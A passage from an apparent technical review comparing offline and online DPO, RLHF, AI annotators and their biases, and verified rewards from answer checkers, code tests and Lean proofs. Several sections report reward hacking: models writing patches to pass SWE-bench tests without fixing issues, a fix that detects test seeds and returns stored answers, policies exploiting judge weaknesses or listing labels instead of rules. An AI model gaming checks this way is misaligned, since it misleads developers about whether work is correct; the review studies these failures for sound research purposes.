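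Tang and colleagues found that high-quality responses did little for offline training when they were far from the policy being trained. They generated an offline dataset with a fully trained online policy, whose responses were much better than the original ones, but training on this dataset barely improved the starting policy. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. For a developer who can generate responses only once, this favours sampling from the policy about to be trained over the strongest model available.

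The team also checked whether offline policies were poor at telling good responses from bad ones. The separate preference models were more accurate, at 70% to 90% on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that ranked stored pairs more accurately did not generate better responses. The online policies generated the best responses even though they ranked the stored pairs correctly less than half the time.

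When the loss was changed so that the policy imitated the better response in each pair, online training kept its advantage on most datasets, but shuffled online data now worked about as well. The order of the data may therefore matter most for losses that compare two responses, such as DPO's and IPO's. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to up to 11 billion parameters.

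### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally capable. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when one or both cannot represent the correct answer. They first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from the models' limits:

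| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimal one, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO looks for the policy whose implied rewards best match the comparisons, and that policy can be worse. Fresh responses do not always fix this. The paper constructs a case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

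If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong reward. DPO avoids this problem because the policy can fit the comparisons directly. When both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can do better than both because training on fresh responses focuses the policy's limited capacity on the kinds of response it now produces.

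The paper then considers limited data, which is relevant to the claim that judges are easier to learn. A reward model only has to score complete responses, but a DPO policy has to learn, at every token, how promising the possible continuations are. That depends on both the reward and the reference model, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task with two-token responses. Each token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first token. With n comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward is at most proportional to (k log d) / n for a suitable reward model and at least proportional to d / n for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

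That result relies on fitting the reward model with a limit on how many features it uses, which is hard to compute when d is large. For a faster method, the paper proves only that the error shrinks in proportion to √( (k log d) / n ). The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least around d². At those sizes, the faster method's guarantee is no better than the limit for DPO, so the theory does not establish an advantage for reward models that are practical to train.

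The paper's experiments agree with the main predictions, but they are small. The team used GPT-2 Large and treated a separate model's judgments of harmlessness as correct. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward model was accurate, and worse when the reward model was limited and the policy was not. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO-trained policies did when data was scarce.

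These results help explain why a larger reward model is only sometimes worth the extra compute. For summaries, Swamy and colleagues found no visible benefit from a reward model larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same comparisons, PPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but its average over all the benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The smaller reward model seems to have limited the policy in mathematics, but not in most other areas.

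## Online DPO with an AI annotator

In online DPO with AI feedback, a language model labels the policy's new responses directly, so the method needs no reward model. A developer can change the labelling criteria by rewriting the annotator's prompt. The reliability of the labels depends on how accurately the annotator judges the policy's current responses.

### One training step

In the version Guo and colleagues introduced, the annotator's instructions list the criteria, such as coherence, accuracy and coverage for summaries, and end with a request for a "1" or a "2". The annotator writes no explanation. Its preference is the probability it gives each token, averaged over both orders of the two responses.

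Averaging the annotator's probabilities over both orders prevents a constant position bias from changing which response is preferred. Suppose the annotator's log-odds in favour of response A are q + b when A comes first and q − b when it comes second, where q reflects quality and b is the bias. With q = 0.4 and b = 1, the annotator gives A a probability of 80% in first position and 35% in second. The average is 58%, so A, the better response, gets the preferred label. The average exceeds 50% for any positive q, but a large b brings it close to 50%, where small irregularities can decide the label.

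The update ignores one effect of changing the policy. If ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair, the full gradient of the average loss is

E[ ∇ℓ + ℓ · ∇( log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x) ) ]

The second term appears because changing the policy also changes which pairs it generates for the annotator to label. Following this term would make the policy avoid generating pairs that it ranks differently from the annotator, which lowers the loss without improving the responses. Guo and colleagues drop this term and treat each new pair as if it came from a fixed dataset.

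Online DPO needs many labels. In the first 2,000 steps, the annotator made 512,000 judgements because it judged each of the 256,000 pairs in both orders. On summarisation, online DPO overtook offline DPO only after about 4,000 steps, by which time the annotator had made more than a million judgements.

### What human raters preferred

In the main experiments, the policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and the annotator was PaLM 2-L, the largest. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones. Offline DPO used the human labels that came with each dataset. Three people then scored the responses from 1 to 5:

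| Task | Online DPO won | Tied | Offline DPO won | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The advantage of online training also held with the IPO loss. On summaries, online IPO beat offline IPO in 65% of comparisons and lost in 4%. In a four-way comparison, raters preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time. Offline DPO and two methods that trained against a fixed reward model each won 7% or less, and the rest were ties.

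Online DPO also wrote longer responses, which raters often favour. When Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, online DPO still scored higher.

Changing the annotator's prompt steered the policy. Asking the annotator to favour helpful and short answers cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking it to favour very short ones cut the average to 40. The human score for helpfulness fell from 4.08 to 3.72 with the first prompt and to 3.26 with the second, which is still slightly above the starting model's 3.19. With a reward model, the same change would have required new labels and retraining.

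### Fresh responses or a better annotator?

The online DPO runs used fresh responses labeled by PaLM 2-L, while the offline DPO runs used stored responses labeled by people. Because both the responses and the labelers differed, the human ratings can't show how much of the gain came from using fresh responses.

A test of annotator size helps, because it varies the annotator and keeps the responses fresh. Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged how often online DPO's summaries beat those of each alternative:

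| Annotator | Against starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With the two smaller annotators, online DPO lost to offline DPO more often than it won, so fresh responses did not make up for the weaker labels. The difference was smaller when humans judged the responses than when Gemini Pro did. Human raters gave online DPO with the smallest annotator an average score of 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46.

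A control run supports the same conclusion. The team trained a reward model on PaLM 2-L's labels, kept it fixed and used it as the annotator for online DPO. The resulting policy beat one trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, but it won less than 30% of the time against the online DPO policy trained directly on PaLM 2-L's labels. Both online DPO policies trained on fresh responses, so the difference between them came from the annotator. The reward model may have been less accurate than PaLM 2-L from the start, or it may have become less accurate as the policy changed, and the experiment does not show which.

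The most direct test of whether fresh responses help by themselves would be offline DPO on the stored responses with labels from PaLM 2-L, but Guo and colleagues do not report this. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same scorer in all their runs, so their results are better evidence that fresh responses do help by themselves. The PaLM results show that the benefit can disappear if the annotator is poor.

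Online DPO can beat offline DPO even when the annotator is smaller than the policy. With PaLM 2-S as the policy on the helpfulness task, online DPO won 59% of comparisons against offline DPO when PaLM 2-XS was the annotator, and 89% when PaLM 2-L was.

PaLM 2-L's labels may have been about as accurate as an individual person's. PaLM 2-L agreed with human labels 69% to 73% of the time. If the human flip rate was 16%, as estimated for InstructGPT, and PaLM 2-L's errors were independent of the human errors, this agreement implies that PaLM 2-L's flip rate was between 16% and 22%. If they tended to make the same mistakes, PaLM 2-L's true flip rate would be higher.

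### Sensitivity to presentation order

The order of the responses affects some newer judges much more than others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including several released in early 2026. They measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts favouring the first response was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human judgements, this bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

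The share of individual verdicts that change with the order is more relevant to training. Among the 16 judges tested for this, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one response is objectively correct. Other studies report much higher rates:

- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, when ties were not allowed.
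- In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the rate was 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 78.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini on another.

Part of the variation probably comes from how similar the responses are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with teachers' rankings of texts by how easy they are for students. The inconsistent verdicts were mostly on pairs the teachers ranked close together. Online DPO samples both responses from the same policy, so many of its pairs will be close. Benchmarks that compare different models may therefore understate this inconsistency.

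A judge's position bias on one task doesn't reliably predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 795 pairs of summaries for which Haiku chose the same position in both orders, and in 794 of them it chose the second. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, but its answers were almost perfectly consistent when the same question was repeated.

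If a judge returns only a choice, without probabilities, and that choice changes when the order of the two responses is swapped, the pair counts as a tie. If 30% of pairs are ties, labelling them at random would get half of them wrong, adding 15 percentage points to the flip rate. Discarding them avoids those errors, but the policy has to generate about 1.4 times as many pairs to get the same number of labels.

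### Agreement with people

Raw agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If first-response wins, second-response wins and ties were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties, and how judges handled those pairs probably explains much of the remaining gap.

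The judges differed more on JudgeBench, where raw agreement with the labels ranged from 65% to 96%, and kappa from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B was among the best five judges on MT-Bench but among the worst three on JudgeBench. A developer who wants correct answers therefore can't rely on an annotator's agreement with people's general preferences. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off in these tests, which could have changed the results.

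### Length

Length bias looks much smaller in recent judges. In the same tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every model. But the tests used only one prompt and didn't control for quality. A judge that favours length could still show no correlation if the longer responses were slightly worse.

Training can also amplify a bias too small to matter in a test, as with sycophancy in PPO-RLHF. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), He, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with a 72-billion-parameter one as annotator. On the helpfulness task, responses averaged 275 characters after offline DPO on human labels and 654 after online DPO. On the harmlessness task, they averaged 115 characters after offline DPO and 45 after online DPO. A longer answer can be more helpful and a short refusal can be safer, so the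 change in length doesn't prove bias, but it does give a developer a reason to compare responses of equal length.

### Accepting wrong answers

Judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that checked responses against scientific marking criteria. It had a false positive rate of 19.8% and a false negative rate of 4.4%. But one reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Errors also depend on the difficulty of the problem. Another verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

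These rates translate directly into a flip rate. Suppose a judge marks two responses separately, one correct and one wrong, and the developer breaks ties at random. If its errors on the two are independent, the chance of a reversed label is

flip rate = (1 − J) / 2

The language-model checker cited earlier, with J of about 0.50, would therefore reverse about 25% of these labels. Its marks would put only 56% of pairs in the right order and 5% in the wrong order, with the other 39% tied. At a 25% flip rate, the bound for robust DPO requires four times as many labels as it would with clean labels.

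Random tie-breaking is the better case. If both answers look correct, the judge may choose based on style, and the policy can learn to produce that style. If both answers are wrong, the judge still has to pick one, and the update makes that answer more probable relative to the other.

Some judges also approve responses that have no useful content but contain certain superficial patterns. Gupta and Joshi report that the success rates of such attacks vary greatly between judges and that larger models are not reliably safer. Training a judge on known attacks greatly reduces its errors on them but leaves it somewhat vulnerable to new ones. Even without an outside attacker, a policy can find such a pattern during training and collapse into repeating it.

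### Several judges, the same mistakes

A panel of judges would remove many errors if its members made different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / ( 1 + (k − 1) φ )

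where φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Three judges would take three times the compute of one and be worth 1.7 votes.

The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the main dataset's questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, it was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. On RewardBench, which consists of pairs of responses, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

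Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. They still count as errors for a developer trying to match most people's preferences. The results support using annotator compute on the best available judge before adding others.

Shared errors also affect evaluation, because the win rate can rise when the policy exploits errors that the annotator and the evaluating model have in common. Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro for evaluation to reduce this risk, but it and the annotator both came from Google, so their human ratings are stronger evidence.

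### Feedback or demonstrations?

A strong annotator could also write good responses for the policy to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that many reported gains from AI feedback arise because the model giving feedback is stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose responses came from GPT-3.5. One version of each base model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's responses to all the prompts. A second was trained to imitate its responses to 10% of them, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. GPT-4 also judged the results. AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of the base models.

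A third version was trained to imitate GPT-4's responses. It matched or beat the version with AI feedback for every base model, even though GPT-4 both provided that version's feedback and judged the results. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial demonstrations, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The team illustrates a possible reason with an artificial problem that has 100 possible responses. The strong model's responses cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the policy's around the 40th. Learning from 500,000 perfectly labeled comparisons of the policy's responses still gave a worse result than imitating the strong model, because the comparisons included almost no excellent responses to reinforce.

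This explanation applies less fully to online DPO. Sharma and colleagues used stored pairs in their main experiments, whereas an online policy can learn from comparisons between its own responses, which get better during training. They did test PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, but it gained at most 3.4 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for imitating GPT-4. They suspect that their limited compute partly explains PPO's poor result.

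The PaLM 2 experiments do not settle the question, because they don't include a policy trained to imitate PaLM 2-L. But a stronger annotator can't explain all of their gains, since online DPO still beat the starting model in 82% of comparisons when the annotator was the same size as the policy.

For a developer with access to a strong model, imitating its responses is therefore a necessary baseline. Writing one response also takes a quarter of the operations needed to judge a pair in both orders, although slow generation can cancel that advantage. The case for feedback is stronger when the policy is already close to the strong model, or when good responses are easier to recognise than to write. Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people often find it easier to compare detailed answers than to write them.

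### Scores instead of choices

A binary choice doesn't show how much better the preferred response is. He et al. asked AI annotators to score each response separately, then treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They compared these labels with direct choices for ten annotators on the same three tasks. The score-based labels agreed with human labels more often in all 28 comparisons that produced valid results. For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement rose from 72.8% to 79.3% on summaries and from 60.3% to 81.6% on harmlessness. For GPT-4 on helpfulness, it rose only from 73.7% to 73.8%.

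The comparison may be slightly unfair to direct choices because the team averaged the agreement rates for the two orders. Averaging the annotator's probabilities before choosing a label could have given better labels. Either way, scoring takes half as many operations, because the annotator reads each response once instead of reading both responses in both orders.

The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy in several ways. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt and needs no value model. Direct advantage regression (DAR), the team's own method, imitates the policy's responses with more weight on those that score above average. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each policy beat the reference model:

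| Method | Labels | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human choices | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| Online DPO | AI choices | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | AI scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | AI scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

The methods that used scores needed only a third to a fifth as many annotations as those that used choices. Their final results were less consistent, with RLOO ending up close to online DPO and PPO doing worse on all three tasks. The form of the label therefore seems to affect how quickly the policy learns more than how good it becomes, and the update rule matters too.

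DAR comes close to imitating the better responses and ignoring the rest, so its results don't show that fine differences between scores matter. Before an adjustment for distance from the reference model, each response's weight is exp( A / (α + β) ), where A is how many standard deviations its score is above the average, and α and β set the strength of two KL penalties. In tests on helpfulness, the best setting for α + β was 0.05, with weights capped at 20. At that setting, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average already reaches the cap, while a response 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05.

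### Choosing which pairs to label

Since every label takes compute, a developer might generate extra responses and send only the most informative pairs to the annotator. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. The method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in the rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities.

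With GPT-5 mini as both annotator and judge on the harmlessness task, random selection gave higher win rates against the starting model. Active selection did better on standard tests of general ability:

| Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in test accuracy, random | Change in test accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
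| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, so random selection could complete about 20 cycles in the time active selection takes for one.

Active selection was most useful in unstable runs with weaker judges. When a small reward model labelled the pairs for Gemma 2B, random selection lowered test accuracy by 12.4 points on average, while active selection lowered it by 0.4. The results for random selection varied widely between runs. In one collapsed run with another reward model, the policy produced only empty responses and still had a win rate above 70%. A better judge seems a more direct fix for that kind of failure than active selection. The experiments covered only one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a method that needs less compute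 might still be worthwhile, especially if people provide the labels.

### A policy that judges itself

The policy can also act as its own annotator. This saves the memory a separate model would need, and it can work if the policy recognises good responses more reliably than it writes them. However, Guo and colleagues point out that the annotator then can't be larger or better than the policy. The closest test in their paper used PaLM 2-XS in both roles, but the annotator was a separate model that did not change during training.

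On questions with short answers, a common form of self-judging rewards responses that match the policy's most frequent answer. This can work well at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most frequent answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the most frequent answer was wrong, most of the wrong responses gave a different answer, so they correctly received no reward.

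The errors grow as the policy becomes more uniform. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. On a full training set, every self-generated reward in that study eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In a separate experiment, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

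## Verified feedback from answer keys, tests and proof checkers

Verified feedback checks every response against an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. It assumes that the key or tests are correct, that responses that pass are the kind the developer wants, and that the policy sometimes produces one that passes.

### One GRPO step

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a GRPO step into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating. Normalising turns each response's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

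Suppose the policy attempts the earlier arithmetic problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 79.637, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

GRPO's update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response according to that response's advantage, with the same clipping as PPO. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the full objective, which also averages over each response's tokens. GRPO therefore penalizes each token in a wrong 2,000-token response half as much as each token in a wrong 1,000-token response.

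The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

### Groups that teach nothing

The policy learns nothing from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the group mean. Such groups are common on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, all eight responses fail in 43% of groups, and at a success rate of 1%, they all fail in 92%. Generating 64 responses instead of eight would reduce the 92% to 53%, but would take eight times the compute. Some GRPO variants discard groups in which every response gets the same reward, but only after using compute to generate them.

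Rad and colleagues work out the average speed of learning in a simplified model where each prompt has its own success rate q and the verifier is perfect. The rate of improvement is proportional to

[ q (1 − q) ]^(3/2)

Under the formula, a prompt with a 1% success rate improves about 127 times more slowly than one with a 50% rate, and a prompt with a success rate of exactly zero never improves. But real policies use the same parameters for every prompt, so practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones, an effect the formula leaves out.

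A developer can also pair correct responses with wrong ones for DPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. The group in the worked example allows 12 such pairs, but a group that is all right or all wrong allows none, so DPO can't learn from those prompts either. The two methods also weight responses differently. GRPO gives a correct response seven times the advantage when it is the only correct one in eight as when seven are correct, while a DPO pair doesn't include how many other responses were right.

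### From Tülu 3 to current practice

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the final stage of its open training recipe, which follows supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1 (2025) with popularising the approach by pairing such rewards with GRPO.

Many research groups have since copied DeepSeek's method of starting from a pretrained model and skipping supervised fine-tuning. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Each batch had 1,024 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and up to 8,192 tokens per response. A run took about three days on 32 GPUs.

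Their settings also show how practice has moved away from the original GRPO. They used no KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage can rise to 0.128 before the incentive to increase it ends. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

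### Answer matching

An answer checker converts the final answer to a standard form, then compares it with the key. A pass means that the two match under the checker's rules. The most common error is rejecting a correct answer because it is written in a form the rules don't cover.

Huang and colleagues measured this on 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the true labels, which agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses (a kappa of 0.93). On the responses from the strongest model, three widely used checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower:

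| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Average recall on mathematics ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. Some correct answers were rejected because they were written differently from the key, such as 45° instead of π/4, or n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 instead of the symbol for choosing four items from n. Recall was lower for stronger models because they solve more of the complex problems whose answers are hard to match.

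High precision doesn't guarantee an equally low false positive rate. If 80% of responses are correct, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 accepts about 3.6% of the wrong ones.

A checker's configuration matters as much as the choice of software. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. The audit also found a configuration that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more. A policy could in principle learn to exploit that error, whereas rejecting correct answers for their format only removes some of the policy's rewards.

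A small language model can recheck the answers that a rule checker rejects, to recover those that were correct. Huang and colleagues found that adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the Hugging Face checker's recall on Skywork-OR1 from 0.88 to 0.90 but lowered its precision from 0.99 to 0.95. On DeepScaleR, recall rose from 0.94 to 0.97 and precision stayed near 0.99. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests checkers on more complex answers. A general 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the true labels 92% of the time, while models fine-tuned for checking agreed less than 90% of the time, mostly because they rejected correct answers.

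Verified feedback is unreliable when the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study which found that 16.4% of a model's answers marked wrong were actually correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of questions about database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

### Test suites

A program that passes a test suite may still fail on inputs the suite doesn't cover, so the usual error is to accept a wrong program. HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, had so few tests that expanding them 80-fold lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 19% to 29%.

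Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. A language model tried to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on additional inputs, and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 22.4% of 49 tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% on the same tests. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers these figures to 8.2% and 21.8%.

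Those patches came from models trying to fool the tests. To measure how often wrong patches pass otherwise, Rajan ran 873 patches that the developers of a public training set had kept because they passed its tests. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, so the precision of these tests was about 0.93, compared with at least 0.99 for the mathematics checkers. The share of wrong fixes ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two AI reviews, and no person checked the labels. One wrong fix recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table.

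Tests can also reject correct programs, and in some datasets this is the larger problem. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) checked the tests in CodeContests, a large set of competitive programming problems, against 1.72 million submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The dataset's developers had produced many tests by altering existing inputs, and only 67.1% of the generated tests obeyed the rules in the problem statement. An invalid test might, for example, require a program to order tasks that depend on each other in a circle, which is impossible. The dataset also stored only one expected output for problems with many valid outputs.

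Wang and colleagues used one language model to write programs that generate tests, and another to write programs that check whether those tests are valid. Each problem also had a third program to recognise alternative correct answers. Together, these programs nearly doubled the number of problems whose tests reliably accepted correct solutions and rejected incorrect ones.

Adding tests often makes a suite reject more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference fix. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), new tests for one problem cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of correct programs accepted fell from 100% to 80.5%. The suite became slightly worse by Youden's index (the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong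 programs accepted), which fell from 0.80 to 0.78. The change may still be worthwhile, since a policy can learn to exploit wrong acceptances.

### Proof checkers

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms, but the kernel doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem.

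*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions. Its automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them. The versions overlap and many flags are false alarms, so neither figure is an error rate. Half of the proven faults came from one release that stated its problems as axioms, which a policy could cite as proof.

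Other faults came from translating problems into Lean. One statement about vector spaces is false as written because it omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Lean's arithmetic can also change a problem's meaning, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero (2 − 3 = 0) and division by zero gives zero. In another problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

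Such faults can raise or lower scores. The team corrected 20 problems that were impossible as stated. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A statement weaker than the original raises scores instead. An AI system called Aristotle resolved problem 124 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

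The software around the kernel can also fail. Before Lean 4.20, a bug let one command report success without a complete proof, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Newer versions and stricter checking tools close known loopholes of this kind, but translating statements into Lean still requires judgement. Reliability can drop considerably when a language model does the translation during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, with a precision of 84.5%.

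### Right answers from bad reasoning

Most answer checkers evaluate only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a valid derivation. A policy guessing at random on four-option questions would get two of eight right on average. The answers in the worked example could therefore all be guesses, and each correct one would still get an advantage of +1.73.

A correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess when it is a number or formula. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The pretrained model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. Training depends on what share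 of the rewarded answers had valid reasoning, but these counts show only that valid solutions existed among the samples.

Bad reasoning can also be systematic. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only whether the rule labels the examples correctly. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks every step. Developers who care only about the final answer may not mind the bad reasoning.

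### Does the training add abilities?

Since GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already produces, researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate q, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

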